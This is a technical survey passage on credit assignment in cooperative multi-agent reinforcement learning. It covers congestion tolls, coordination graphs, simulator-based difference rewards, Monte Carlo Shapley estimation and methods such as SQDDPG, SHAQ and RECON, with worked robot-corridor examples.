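These hardness results describe the worst case, and many games are easier because of how their agents interact. If only the number of agents on each road matters, or if each agent affects only a few others, even exact pivot charges can take little computation. Without such structure, a simulator that can rerun the same moment still yields exact difference rewards.

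### Interchangeable agents

Suppose thirty robots have to cross the building. Corridor A still takes $x$ minutes when $x$ robots use it, but corridor B now takes 24.5 minutes. There are $2^{30}$, or about 1.07 billion, joint actions. The total travel time, however, depends only on how many robots take A:

$$C(x) = x^2 + 24.5\,(30 - x).$$

Since $x$ runs from 0 to 30, finding the optimum takes 31 evaluations. The lowest total is 585 minutes, with 12 robots on A. Selfish robots keep switching to A until 24 of them use it, for a total of 723 minutes.

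Computing the pivot charges takes one more search, over the 30 possible counts for 29 robots. The best total without one robot is 560.5 minutes, so each robot's presence adds 24.5. A robot on A spends 12 minutes and has a pivot charge of 12.5, while a robot on B spends 24.5 minutes and has a charge of zero. The two searches together take 61 evaluations instead of 17.2 billion. Computing the Shapley values takes no further evaluations, because identical agents get equal shares of the total, or 19.5 minutes each.

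With $n$ agents and $m$ actions, there are $\binom{n+m-1}{m-1}$ possible sets of counts. For eight agents with twenty actions, that is 2.2 million sets of counts, compared with 25.6 billion joint actions. For a fixed number of actions, the number of sets grows only polynomially with the number of agents. If there are a few types of agent, each type needs separate counts, so fifteen urgent and fifteen ordinary robots with two actions each have $16 \times 16 = 256$ combinations. If every agent is different, counting doesn't reduce the number of combinations.

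### The marginal-cost toll

Roads are the standard application. In a congestion game, each user picks a set of resources, such as the roads along a route, and the cost of each resource depends only on how many users pick it. Let $\ell(x)$ be the travel time on a road with $x$ drivers. Together they spend $x\,\ell(x)$, and a little more traffic raises this total at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dx}\big[x\,\ell(x)\big] = \ell(x) + x\,\ell'(x).$$

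The term $\ell(x)$ is the additional driver's own travel time, and $x\,\ell'(x)$ is the external cost, because the additional driver delays each of the $x$ drivers on the road by $\ell'(x)$. A marginal-cost toll charges drivers this external cost, so a driver who minimises travel time plus toll picks the route that adds least to total travel time.

The derivative treats traffic as a continuous flow. When drivers are counted individually and the others' routes are held fixed, the exact external cost is $(x-1)\,[\ell(x) - \ell(x-1)]$. With 12 robots on corridor A, this formula gives 11 minutes and the toll formula gives 12. Either figure takes one small calculation per road.

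Ramos, da Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Toll-based reinforcement learning for efficient equilibria in route choice*, show that drivers can often work out the toll without even counting the traffic. Many standard travel-time functions have the form $\ell(x) = F + p\,x^{\beta}$, where $F$ is the travel time on an empty road. The toll is then

$$x\,\ell'(x) = \beta\,p\,x^{\beta} = \beta\,\big(\ell(x) - F\big).$$

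If $\beta$ is 4 and a road that takes 10 minutes when empty takes 12 today, the toll is worth 8 minutes. To calculate it, the driver needs only the road's constants and their own travel time.

In their algorithm, toll-based Q-learning, each driver keeps a value estimate for each of its routes. Every day it takes the route with the best estimate or, with a probability that shrinks over time, a random one. After the trip it adds the toll to its travel time and moves the route's estimate towards the negative of the sum. Charging afterwards matters because traffic changes while the drivers learn. If a road with $\ell(x) = x$ carries 6, 10 and then 5 drivers, tolls based on the previous day's traffic would be 0, 6 and 10, whereas the correct tolls are 6, 10 and 5.

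Ramos and colleagues tested the algorithm on 15 road networks with between 1,700 and 360,600 drivers, for 10,000 simulated days each. They scored each result by how close the average travel time came to the best known value. Toll-based drivers reached 99.8% on average, drivers trained on difference rewards 99.7%, and selfish learners 90.7%. Ramos and colleagues attribute the toll's slightly higher score to its greater accuracy. This explanation is doubtful because a difference reward ranks a driver's routes by their exact effect on the average, which the toll only approximates. The gap was also not significant at their own 5% threshold. The toll's real advantage is that it needs no central authority to calculate travel times for the whole network with one driver missing.

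*Reinforcement Learning-based Sequential Route Recommendation for System-Optimal Traffic Assignment* (2025) uses the same formula to compute the reward for a system that recommends routes, summing $\ell(x) + x\,\ell'(x)$ over the roads on each route.

### Where the toll fails

Ramos and colleagues also argue that their drivers converge to the system optimum, but they rely on a 1956 theorem about continuous traffic that does not fully apply to indivisible drivers. In their own example, ten drivers choose between a route that always takes 10 minutes and one that takes $x$ minutes when $x$ drivers use it. The optimum puts five drivers on each route, for a total of 75 minutes, and the toll makes this an equilibrium. But having four drivers on the second route is also an equilibrium, with a total of 76 minutes, because a fifth would face 5 minutes of travel plus a toll of 5, which is no better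 than 10 minutes on the first route.

The loss can be much larger in other networks, even when the toll is the exact external cost. Suppose two robots each have a corridor next to them that takes 1 minute to cross alone, or 2 minutes each if both robots use it. A robot can also reach the other's corridor by a detour of 1.5 minutes. The robots take 2 minutes in total if each uses its own corridor, and 5 if each uses the other's. In the second case, a robot that switched back to its own corridor would spend 2 minutes there and pay a toll of 1 for delaying the other robot. That total of 3 is more than the 2.5 minutes it takes now, so it doesn't switch. Without the toll it would switch, and the other robot would then do the same.

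As the detour approaches 2 minutes, the bad equilibrium approaches three times the optimal total. Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* that 3 is the worst ratio under marginal-cost tolls when travel times rise linearly with traffic. For the same travel times, the worst ratio is 2.5 with no toll and 2.012 with the best toll that uses only information about its own road. When travel times grow with the fourth power of traffic, the worst ratio is 391 with marginal-cost tolls and 268 with no toll.

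These are worst cases over all networks. Paccagnan and colleagues cite earlier work in which marginal-cost tolls become optimal as the number of drivers on a fixed network grows. This is consistent with the good results with thousands of drivers. They also assume that everyone values time equally. In *Toll-Based Learning for Minimising Congestion under Heterogeneous Preferences*, Ramos, Rădulescu and colleagues extend the algorithm to drivers who value time and money differently, and add a mechanism that makes them report their preferences truthfully.

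### Credit from counts

Counts also help when nobody has a formula for the costs. *Credit Assignment for Collective Multiagent RL with Global Rewards* (Nguyen, Kumar and Lau, 2018) studies teams in which only the agents' combined influence matters, not their identities, and in which the team's reward does not split into individual rewards. A critic for such a team can take as input the number of agents that choose each action in each state. The derivative of its prediction with respect to one of these counts estimates what one more agent would contribute by choosing that action in that state.

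In the thirty-robot example, the derivative of the total with respect to the number of robots on A is $2x$, or 24 minutes when $x = 12$. The exact marginal cost of one robot on A, with the others' routes fixed, is 23 minutes. The derivative becomes a better approximation as the population grows, and the mean-field approximation is based on the same fact.

In *Credit Assignment For Collective Multiagent RL With Global Rewards*, Nguyen and colleagues report that their method finds significantly better solutions than earlier methods for taxi fleets, patrols and grid navigation. One of the paper's conference reviewers considered the contribution limited because the method seems to need a large population and agents that can observe how many others are near them.

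### Agents with few neighbours

Planning for agents that are all different can still be easy if each interacts with only a few others. A coordination graph has one node per agent and a link between any two agents whose actions jointly affect the reward. In 2001, Carlos Guestrin, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr proposed finding the best joint action on such a graph by variable elimination, which removes the agents one at a time.

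Suppose four robots set off one after another, so that each can get in the way of only the robots just before and after it. Corridor A takes 1 minute and corridor B takes 2.5. If two consecutive robots both take A, this adds 2 minutes to the total for robots 1 and 2, 3 minutes for robots 2 and 3, and 1 minute for robots 3 and 4.

Robot 4's best choice depends only on what robot 3 does. If robot 3 takes A, robot 4 adds 2 minutes by taking A and 2.5 by taking B, so its best choice is A. If robot 3 takes B, robot 4's best choice is again A, which adds only 1 minute. We record these two results and remove robot 4. Then, for each action of robot 2, we find robot 3's best choice, counting the minutes recorded for robot 4, and continue this way along the chain. Each entry below gives the removed robot's best choice and the lowest total for that robot and all those behind it.

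| Robot removed | If the robot ahead takes A | If the robot ahead takes B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, 2 minutes | A, 1 minute |
| 3 | B, 3.5 minutes | A, 3 minutes |
| 2 | B, 5.5 minutes | A, 4.5 minutes |

Robot 1 takes A, because the total is $1 + 5.5 = 6.5$ minutes with A and $2.5 + 4.5 = 7$ with B. Reading the table back from the bottom, we find that robot 2 takes B and robots 3 and 4 take A.

This takes 14 small calculations, four for each row of the table and two for robot 1, which is barely fewer than trying all 16 joint actions. But a chain of $n$ agents with $m$ actions each takes only $(n-1)\,m^2 + m$ calculations, so the savings grow with the chain. Thirty robots take 118 calculations instead of 1.07 billion, and eight agents with twenty actions each take 2,820 instead of 25.6 billion.

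Pivot charges also take little computation here. Without robot 1, robot 2 moves to A and robot 3 to B, and the others can finish in 4.5 minutes. This figure is already in the table because a robot on B delays nobody. With robot 1 present, the others take 5.5 minutes, so robot 1's pivot charge is 1 minute even though it delays nobody. Removing robot 1 changes the best choice even for robot 3, although the two never interact directly.

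Even the Shapley values are manageable to compute when the robots form a chain. The robots missing from a coalition split the chain into stretches that do not affect one another, and a chain of thirty robots has only 465 different stretches. Once we know the lowest cost of each stretch, we can add up the marginal costs without listing all $2^{30}$ coalitions.

### The cost depends on the width of the graph

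In general, removing an agent takes one calculation for each combination of its own actions and the actions of its remaining neighbours. The result depends on all those neighbours, so the algorithm links them to one another. The induced width $w$ is the largest number of neighbours any agent has when the algorithm removes it. The whole calculation takes at most about $n\,m^{w+1}$ steps, so the exponent depends on $w$ instead of the number of agents.

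A chain has width 1 and a ring has width 2, however long they are. If one agent interacts with all the others and they do not interact among themselves, eliminating the outer agents first gives width 1, but eliminating the central agent first gives width $n-1$. Finding the best order is NP-hard, although simple rules often produce a good one.

Elimination reduces the work much less as the graph becomes denser. A ten-by-ten grid of agents has width 10. With two actions per agent, elimination takes only about 200,000 steps. With twenty, removing a single agent can take $20^{11}$ steps, or about 200 trillion. If every pair of agents interacts, the width is $n-1$ and elimination doesn't reduce the work at all. Elimination is therefore consistent with the problem being hard when any pairs of agents can conflict.

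Averages are much easier to compute than optima. When the reward is a sum of terms for pairs of agents and the agents choose independently given the state, its average is the sum of the pairs' averages. To compare one agent's actions, we need only the terms that include that agent. With eight agents and twenty actions each, that means $7 \times 20 = 140$ terms per action even if every pair interacts, instead of one for each of the other agents' $20^7 = 1.28$ billion joint actions.

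### How interactions spread over time

The joint value function may not be sparse even if the graph of immediate rewards is. If a robot delays its neighbour now, the neighbour may delay a third robot later, so the third robot's future rewards can depend on the first robot's current action.

*Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Syed and Bai, 2025) gives a method for finding exactly how far such effects reach. The team's reward must be a sum of individual rewards, and it must be known in advance which agents each agent observes and which ones affect its next state and its reward. The method uses this information to draw a Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from each state or action to everything it directly influences at the same or the next time step. Tracing the arrows backwards from all of agent $j$'s future rewards gives the set of agents that its value function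 $Q_j$ can depend on.

Syed and Bai prove that leaving everyone else out of $Q_j$ introduces no error. Replacing agent $i$'s action by a default $c_i$ therefore changes the team's value by

$$Q(s,a) - Q\big(s,(a_{-i},c_i)\big) = \sum_{j:\, i \in I_j} \Big[Q_j(s,a) - Q_j\big(s,(a_{-i},c_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $I_j$ is the set of agents on which $Q_j$ depends. If each set has three agents with twenty actions each, a table for one $Q_j$ needs 8,000 joint actions per state of those agents. The decomposition is exact, but in practice neural networks learn the functions $Q_j$, and their predictions still contain errors. This is also a different kind of decomposition from one that an algorithm learns without knowing who influences whom.

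In a test with nine warehouses that share resources, the average reward reached −0.24 after 6,000 iterations when the critics' inputs excluded irrelevant agents. The same algorithm reached only −0.78 when every critic received the states and actions of all nine. Only the critics' inputs differed, so this is good evidence that excluding irrelevant agents helps.

However, sparse interactions can combine into a dense set of dependencies. In a row of agents, for example, each agent might directly affect the state of the agent on its left and be observed by the agent on its right. Influence then travels left through the states and right through the observations until every agent's value depends on all the other agents. The exact decomposition still holds, but it no longer reduces the size of the calculation.

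For such cases, Syed and Bai count only influences that arrive within a few time steps, reasoning that actions usually affect near rewards more than distant ones. They tested this with forty warehouses in a ring, where every value function depends on all forty. Following influences for only two steps gave the fastest learning and a final reward of −13.73, almost the same as the full version's −13.68. Following them for longer made the truncated version worse. The centralised critics of Lowe and colleagues reached −18.09. The full version included every agent, so its lead over these critics must come from something else, possibly from learning a separate value for each warehouse's reward.

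Truncation reduced the reward more in a simulated building with forty temperature zones on two floors. The exact dependencies linked each zone to all the others on its floor but to none on the other floor. The final reward was −161 for the exact version and −174 for the truncated one.

### Running the simulator again

A simulator can compute exact difference rewards without information about the graph, using one run with the agents' actual actions and one additional run for each agent.

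Tumer and Agogino (2007), in *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management*, computed exact difference rewards using FACET, NASA's simulator of US air traffic. Each agent was a fix, a location on the ground that flight plans pass over, and chose how much distance to require between aircraft passing over it. More distance relieves congestion further along but delays the aircraft behind. The team's reward was the negative of a weighted sum of delay and congestion penalties. With twenty agents, computing the difference rewards took 21 runs per episode.

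Another estimate needs no extra runs. Simulating the number of aircraft in each sector takes seconds, but calculating the penalties from those counts takes microseconds. If the agents' effects on the counts roughly add up, the estimate can start with the observed counts, subtract the average counts over episodes in which the agent chose the same action, and add the average counts over all episodes. Recalculating the penalties from the adjusted counts then gives an approximate difference reward. The table shows the results for 300 aircraft and two congested areas, where higher scores are better.

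| Method | Episodes | Simulator runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact difference reward | 2,100 | 44,100 | −219.9 |
| Estimated difference reward | 2,100 | 2,100 | −232.5 |
| Exact difference reward | 100 | 2,100 | −277.0 |
| Team's reward | 2,100 | 2,100 | −412.6 |
| Best of many random choices | 2,100 | 2,100 | −639.0 |

Training on the exact signal for 100 episodes gave better results than training on the team's reward for 2,100. For the same number of runs, the estimate did better still, because it allowed 21 times as many episodes. This advantage depends on the agents' effects being nearly additive. Early in training, before the averages had settled, the estimate did no better than the team's reward.

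Rerunning the simulation is most useful when effects do not follow a simple formula. In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) simulated 22 vehicles, ten of them automated, choosing between a short route that has to give way at a junction and a slightly longer one with priority. For each automated vehicle, they reran the day without it, keeping the others' routes and the random seed fixed. In one case, a vehicle on the short route was delayed 21 seconds by one vehicle on the other route and 9.6 seconds by another that had set off after it. A toll based only on the number of vehicles on each route would not account for either delay.

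In deterministic traffic, adding this information to the reward cut average travel time from 62–66 seconds to 57–59 for the automated vehicles and from 64–70 to 51–52 for the human drivers. The training signal passed each delay through a function that levels off at 1, so it understated large delays and was not the exact marginal cost. In a model of a real town with 111 drivers, ten of them automated, total travel time fell only from 27,494 to 27,489 seconds, well within the variation between runs.

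In training, this method needs extra runs without each vehicle only for joint actions that actually occur. The number of extra runs per day therefore grows only linearly with the number of vehicles, and ten vehicles need at most 3,000 over 300 days. Psarou and colleagues warn that the number of runs grows exponentially, but they are counting every possible joint action. Ten vehicles choosing between two routes have 1,024 joint actions, and rerunning each of them without each vehicle would take 10,240 runs.

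In both studies each agent acts once per run, so holding the others fixed has a clear meaning. In a longer game, one can either replay the others' later actions as recorded or let their policies respond to the changed situation. Letting them respond gives a difference in $Q$, though random outcomes require averaging over enough runs.

Neither option gives the pivot charge, because each measures the outcome of one altered run, while the charge requires the best joint action without the agent. Suppose each fix could choose among only three distances. With one of the twenty agents left out, the other nineteen would have $3^{19}$, or 1.16 billion, joint actions. At one second per run, trying them all would take 37 years for that agent's charge alone. Retraining the remaining agents for each charge would take only 2,100 runs, or 42,000 for all twenty, but as with V-learning, the results could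 be far from the true charges.

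## How many samples does an estimate need?

When a game has no structure to exploit and too many joint actions to enumerate, we can estimate the average value of agent $i$'s action $b$ by sampling. We draw $K$ combinations of the other agents' actions from their policies, evaluate $Q$ for each combination together with $b$, and take the mean. The accuracy of this Monte Carlo estimate depends on $K$ and on how widely the values vary, but not on the number of possible combinations, just as a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one.

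### A budget from Hoeffding's inequality

If $K$ independent samples all lie in a range of width $R$, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that their mean $\hat\mu$ is far from the true average $\mu$:

$$P\big(|\hat\mu - \mu| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2\,e^{-2K\varepsilon^2/R^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to the acceptable probability of failure $\delta$ and solving for $K$ gives

$$K = \frac{R^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

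If the values span a range of 1, 738 evaluations are enough to estimate their average to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The exact average for eight agents with twenty actions each has 1.28 billion terms. Halving the error takes four times as many evaluations.

The Shapley value is also an average, so the same method works. We shuffle the agents, add them one at a time, evaluate the coalition after each arrival and record how much each agent adds to its value. Each joining order requires $n$ coalition evaluations and gives one marginal contribution per agent. *SHAQ* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2021) points out that shuffling is equivalent to using the Shapley weights as probabilities to draw the coalition that an agent joins.

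To be 95% sure of all $n$ estimates at once, we allow each a failure probability of $\delta/n$. The number of orders is then

$$M = \frac{R^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

For thirty agents with the same range and error, this gives about 1,420 orders, or about 43,000 coalition values instead of $2^{30}$ (1.07 billion). The number of agents appears only inside the logarithm, so even 3,000 agents need just 2,340 orders, although each order then takes 3,000 coalition values.

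In the example of thirty robots and two corridors, the first robot to arrive adds 1 minute, the second 3, the third 5 and so on up to 23 for the twelfth. Every later robot takes corridor B and adds 24.5. The range is 23.5 minutes, so 1,420 orders guarantee that every estimate is within 1.2 minutes of the true Shapley cost of 19.5. The typical error is much smaller, about 0.2 minutes, because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range, not how the values are spread within it. The estimates also add up to exactly 585 minutes, the true total, because the times added in each order do.

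If thirty agents share a total reward of 1, the average share is 0.033, so an estimate with an error of 0.05 could meet the guarantee and still be useless. Reducing the error to a tenth of the average share increases the requirement to 319,000 orders and 9.6 million coalition values.

### What the budget leaves out

The budget leaves out the work of computing each coalition value, which usually takes a search for the coalition's best joint action, or a training run if the members have to learn their best behaviour. If every run takes 2,100 simulations, as in Tumer and Agogino's air traffic study, the 43,000 coalition values would take about 89 million simulations, or nearly three years at one per second. Training may also stop short of the optimum. If it does so more often for large coalitions than for small ones, the estimates have a systematic error that averaging over more joining orders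 won't remove. Sampling takes little computation only if the coalition's members keep the actions they actually took, because each coalition value then takes one evaluation.

Random sampling does not reliably find a maximum. The best of 59 random joint actions has a 95% chance of being in the top 5%, but when there are 25.6 billion joint actions, the top 5% contains 1.28 billion. In the game where only one joint action earns a reward, 738 samples are enough to estimate the average reward to within 0.05, but the chance that they include the rewarded joint action is about 1 in 35 million. Pivot charges are differences between maxima, so random sampling does not make them tractable.

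### Small effects in noisy runs

Often the only way to measure an agent's effect is to run the system with and without it and compare the average returns. Suppose that removing one of $n$ agents changes the average return by $1/n$, and that the return varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1. With $K$ independent runs of each kind, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/K}$. For the effect to be twice the standard error, we need

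$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{K}} = \frac{1}{2n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad K = 8n^2.$$

With 30 agents, estimating one agent's marginal cost takes 7,200 runs with that agent and 7,200 without it. With 300 agents, it takes 720,000 of each. The runs with the full team can be reused for every agent, but each agent needs its own runs without it, so measuring all $n$ agents takes on the order of $n^3$ runs.

The $n^2$ figure applies when the noise affects the whole team, as with the weather or a surge in demand. If the return is instead an average of $n$ independent individual results, its standard deviation shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, so on the order of $n$ runs per agent are enough.

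Common random numbers can remove most of this noise. The two runs use the same random draws, so the same weather and the same demand occur in both, and most of their effect cancels in the subtraction. If the returns of the paired runs have correlation $\rho$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(X - Y) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

If two runs share their randomness and their results have a correlation of 0.99, 72 pairs estimate the difference as precisely as 7,200 pairs of independent runs. Sharing randomness doesn't change the expected difference, so it introduces no bias.

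This method takes some care to program. Suppose a simulator draws the robots' random delays from one list, in order. If we remove robot 4, robot 5 gets the delay meant for robot 4, robot 6 gets robot 5's, and much of the correlation is lost even though the seed is the same. Giving each robot its own stream of random numbers prevents this. The method also helps less in long runs if a small early change leads to completely different later events. It needs a simulator, because we can't repeat a real day with the same weather and one robot fewer.

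### How other agents add noise to training

A policy-gradient method makes many small updates from noisy estimates of each agent's effect and relies on the errors averaging out. The variance of the updates therefore determines how many it needs. *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) proves how this variance depends on the number of agents.

They compare two ways to train agent $i$. One multiplies the gradient of the log-probability of its action by the joint value $Q(s,a)$, which changes with whatever the others happened to do. The other multiplies the gradient by $\bar Q_i(s,a_i)$, the average over the others' actions. Both give the same update on average, but the variance with $Q$ can be higher. The excess is at most

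$$\frac{B_i^2}{1-\gamma^2}\sum_{j\neq i}\epsilon_j^2 \;\le\; (n-1)\,\frac{(\epsilon B_i)^2}{1-\gamma^2},$$

where $B_i$ is the largest possible length of the gradient, $\epsilon_j$ is the largest counterfactual advantage, positive or negative, that agent $j$ can have, and $\epsilon$ is the largest of the $\epsilon_j$. The bound grows linearly with the number of agents. It is only an upper bound, and the sum stays small if few of the other agents matter.

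If agent $i$ learns from its counterfactual advantage, as in COMA, the bound on the excess falls to $(\epsilon_i B_i)^2/(1-\gamma^2)$, which does not depend on the number of agents. Averaging over the agent's own twenty actions therefore removes the growth, without averaging over the other agents' actions. Both results assume that the critic's values are exact.

Most of what remains is noise from the agent's own exploration. For example, the robot that chooses corridor A nine times out of ten gets a total time of 6.5 minutes with A and 6 minutes with B. If $\theta$ is the logarithm of its odds of choosing A, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.1 after A and −0.9 after B. The reward is minus the total time, and the table shows the update to $\theta$ when three different numbers are subtracted from the reward.

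| Subtracted from the reward | Update after A | Update after B | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.65 | +5.4 | −0.045 |
| The robot's average, −6.45 | −0.005 | −0.405 | −0.045 |
| The optimal baseline, −6.05 | −0.045 | −0.045 | −0.045 |

The average update is the same in each case and correctly makes A less likely, but with nothing subtracted, a single trip through B gives a large update in the wrong direction. Subtracting the robot's own average removes most of the noise, and Kuba and colleagues derive a baseline that removes more. It weights each action's value by the action's probability times the squared length of its gradient, so rare actions, which cause large updates, count for more. With two actions and one parameter, as here, this baseline eliminates the noise from the robot's own choice, though with more actions it usually only reduces that noise. In tests on StarCraft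 battles and simulated robots, an approximation to this baseline made training more stable and improved the results of COMA and of a multi-agent version of PPO, another policy-gradient algorithm.

### When removing one agent misleads

Even a very precise estimate of what happens when one agent is removed can misrepresent that agent's contribution. Suppose two robots must lift a heavy crate together for a reward of 1. Removing either one loses the whole reward, so each gets a credit of 1 and the credits sum to 2. If the crate is light enough for one robot and both lift it anyway, removing either loses nothing, so neither gets any credit. The Shapley value is one half for each robot in both cases, which is the main reason to spend computation on evaluating coalitions.

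*Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that shows where the halves come from. The Shapley value splits each group's Harsanyi dividend equally among the group's members. This dividend is the group's value minus the dividends of all smaller groups within it. For the heavy crate, the pair has a dividend of 1 and each robot alone has 0. For the light crate, each robot alone has a dividend of 1 and the pair has −1.

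The heavy crate also causes a problem in training. If one robot lifts while the other does not, the reward is 0 with or without the first robot, so its difference reward is 0 and training doesn't reinforce lifting. Wang and colleagues avoid this by defining a Shapley value for single actions, which fixes the robot's own action and assumes the rest of the coalition responds as well as possible. Lifting then adds 1 if the other robot is already in the coalition and 0 if not, for an average of one half, whatever the other robot is actually doing.

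D++, which Aida Rahmattalabi and colleagues proposed in 2016, works around the same problem with less computation. Besides removing the agent, it calculates how much the reward would rise if $k$ imaginary copies of the agent joined in, and divides that gain by $k$. A robot alone at the heavy crate gets a credit of 1, because one copy would be enough to lift it. If the crate took four robots, adding one or two copies would gain nothing, but adding three would earn the reward, so the robot would get a credit of one third.

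D++ tries up to $n-1$ copies of each of $n$ agents, which takes on the order of $n^2$ evaluations. That is far fewer than evaluating all $2^n$ coalitions, but far more than the $n+1$ evaluations that difference rewards take. For 300 agents, it is up to about 90,000 evaluations instead of 301. D++ doesn't help with the light crate, since extra copies add no more than the superfluous robot does. It also fails if the task needs different kinds of partners, such as a truck and a crane, because it only adds copies of the same agent.

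### Splitting the blame for side effects

*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024) addresses a version of the light crate problem with harm in place of reward. One warehouse robot causes no trouble alone, but when several carry large shelves through a narrow corridor, people can't get past. The penalty levels off as more robots join, so removing one of ten robots from a blocked corridor barely reduces it.

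For each robot, their method, RECON, compares states that differ only in features that both cause the harm and are under that robot's control, such as the size of the shelf it carries. The robot's location and everything about the other robots stay the same, and RECON considers only states that the robots could reach. Moving the robot would also change the penalty, but it would not isolate the effect of carrying a large shelf.

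Let $R_N(s)$ be the joint penalty in state $s$, $R_N^*$ the highest possible penalty, and $s'$ any of the alternative states for robot $i$. The robot's blame $B_i$ is

$$B_i(s) = \frac{b_i(s)}{\sum_j b_j(s)}\,R_N(s), \qquad b_i(s) = \tfrac12\Big(R_N^* + \epsilon + R_N(s) - \min_{s'} R_N(s')\Big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The minimum compares the robot with the best it could have done, not with a default or with its own average. Dividing by the sum makes the blame add up to the whole penalty, so ten robots that block a corridor together do not all escape blame because each was superfluous.

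One drawback of the formula is that it can blame an agent that could not have lowered the penalty. Suppose the penalty is $\ln(N+1)$ when $N$ robots carry large shelves, and that two of the three robots in a corridor do so. The third carries a small shelf and could not have lowered the penalty, but it receives 28% of the blame and the other two receive 36% each, because the term $R_N^*$ is the same for every robot and is large compared with the differences between them. This may be acceptable in a training signal, which only needs to assign more blame for large shelves than for small ones, but it would be unfair to the third robot if the formula were used to charge for harm.

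With 100 simulated robots, the whole procedure took 12.4 minutes in the warehouse, compared with 10 minutes for a version of the difference reward restricted to the same features. Rustagi and Saisubramanian also tested two real robots on a delivery task that made some side effects unavoidable. Side effects occurred in 10% of the states the robots visited with RECON, 39% with the difference reward and 40% with no attempt to avoid them. This version of RECON also learned to predict blame in states it had not seen, which the difference reward did not do, so the choice of alternative states may not explain the whole gap.

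### Learning from sampled coalitions

SQDDPG, from *Shapley Q-value* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), was an early attempt to train agents with Shapley values. It avoids learning the value of each coalition with and without an agent and subtracting one from the other, which the paper describes as difficult and unstable. The difference contains the errors of both values, and these can easily be larger than the agent's contribution. If the two values are 10.3 and 10, an error of 5% in either one exceeds the true difference of 0.3.

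SQDDPG instead trains a neural network to predict the marginal contribution. The network takes as input the state, the agent's action and the actions of the coalition the agent joins, with zeros in place of the absent agents' actions. Averaging the predictions over $M$ random coalitions gives the agent's credit. The training data contain rewards only for the full team, so the algorithm adjusts the network until the agents' credits add up to the right total.

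This avoids the subtraction, but the training error barely constrains how the network splits credit among the agents. Moving one unit of credit from robot 1 to robot 2 would change neither the total nor the error. The error is also squared, so it increases when the total varies from one draw of coalitions to the next. When coalitions are drawn independently for each agent, the squared error discourages the network from giving an agent different credit in different coalitions, even though the Shapley value is meant to account for those differences.

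Most of the experiments used $M = 1$, a single coalition per estimate. In a navigation task with three agents, larger samples sped up learning but barely changed the final performance. With twenty agents, each agent can join $2^{19}$, or 524,288, coalitions, so a single one would be far too few to set a price. In training, however, the errors can average out over many updates.

SQDDPG performed well, but often only slightly better than COMA, which needs no coalitions. The table shows how often simulated cars passed through road junctions without colliding. Lowe and colleagues developed MADDPG.

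| Junction task | Most cars at once | SQDDPG | COMA | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5 | 93.3% | 93.0% | 93.7% |
| Medium | 10 | 89.0% | 82.5% | 87.9% |
| Hard | 20 | 87.0% | 85.3% | 84.2% |

In a chase with three predators, Wang and colleagues also checked whether predators closer to the prey got more credit. The correlation between credit and closeness was 0.32 for SQDDPG and 0.13 for COMA. Closeness is a rough measure of contribution, so these correlations are weak evidence that the credits were fair.

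SHAQ, from 2021, learns one value per agent and makes these values add up to the team's. It uses sampled coalitions only to compute a correction for agents that do not take their best action. When all the agents act optimally, the theory gives each an equal share of the team's value, whatever its role. SHAQ's credits can therefore help to show which agent is acting badly, but they do not show which agent's loss would hurt the team most, which is what people usually want from a Shapley value. As a training method, SHAQ had the highest win rate on five of six hard StarCraft maps, and it solved a hunting task with eight predators at every level of penalty for failed solo attempts, where COMA failed.

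Ding and colleagues report that relying entirely on Shapley credits, as SQDDPG does, seriously harms the speed and stability of training. Their 2025 algorithm, HIS, divides half of the team's value equally and the other half by estimated Shapley values. It trains its central critic on the team's reward and adds the Shapley credits only when it updates the policies. HIS had the best results on all 21 tasks, including some with cooperating simulated robot hands. In tests on three tasks, it also did better than versions of HIS that used only the shared reward or only Shapley credits.

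The drawback of this stability is that an agent that contributes nothing still gets a share, which is one sixth of the total in a team of three. The coalition values are also uncertain, because the critic learns from the full team and has no data on how smaller coalitions would perform.

Wang, Li and colleagues avoid sampling coalitions by building the few properties that uniquely define the Shapley value into the learning algorithm. They introduced this approach in *Shapley Machine* (2025) and developed it in *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for teams in which the algorithm controls only some of the agents. The agents' values must add up to the team's value, and relabelling the agents must not change the value each one receives. The remaining property, linearity, leads to a training target that combines predictions for different numbers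 of steps ahead, with one prediction for each possible coalition.

The number of coalitions is still a problem, because a prediction can't look further ahead than the end of the episode. In a StarCraft battle with ten units against eleven, the 2026 paper counts 511 coalitions (ten agents actually have 1,023), but an episode lasts only 150 steps, so the algorithm stops at 150. In most tests, adding all three properties to an existing algorithm improved learning. Dropping the requirement that the values add up often worked as well or better when the agents had to cooperate with unfamiliar types of partner.

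These gains do not show that the method measures contributions correctly. In an exact calculation, the weight of each coalition's term depends on what that coalition and its subgroups can achieve. The algorithm instead takes the weights from a preset geometric series, so they would be the same for the heavy crate and the light one.

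## What is lost when the joint value or the joint choice is split up?

Sampling works for averages, but it does not reliably find the best joint action, and every sample still requires a value of $Q$. Many learning algorithms for teams deal with both problems by building $Q$ from small functions, each of one or two agents' actions, and fitting these functions to experience. Other methods keep $Q$ whole but let the agents choose one after another. For eight agents with twenty actions each, either approach can reduce the search from 25.6 billion joint actions to 160 evaluations. Variable elimination also avoids the full search by using structure the game has, but the methods below impose a structure whether or not the game has it, so they can get both the marginal costs and the best joint action wrong.

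### One function per agent

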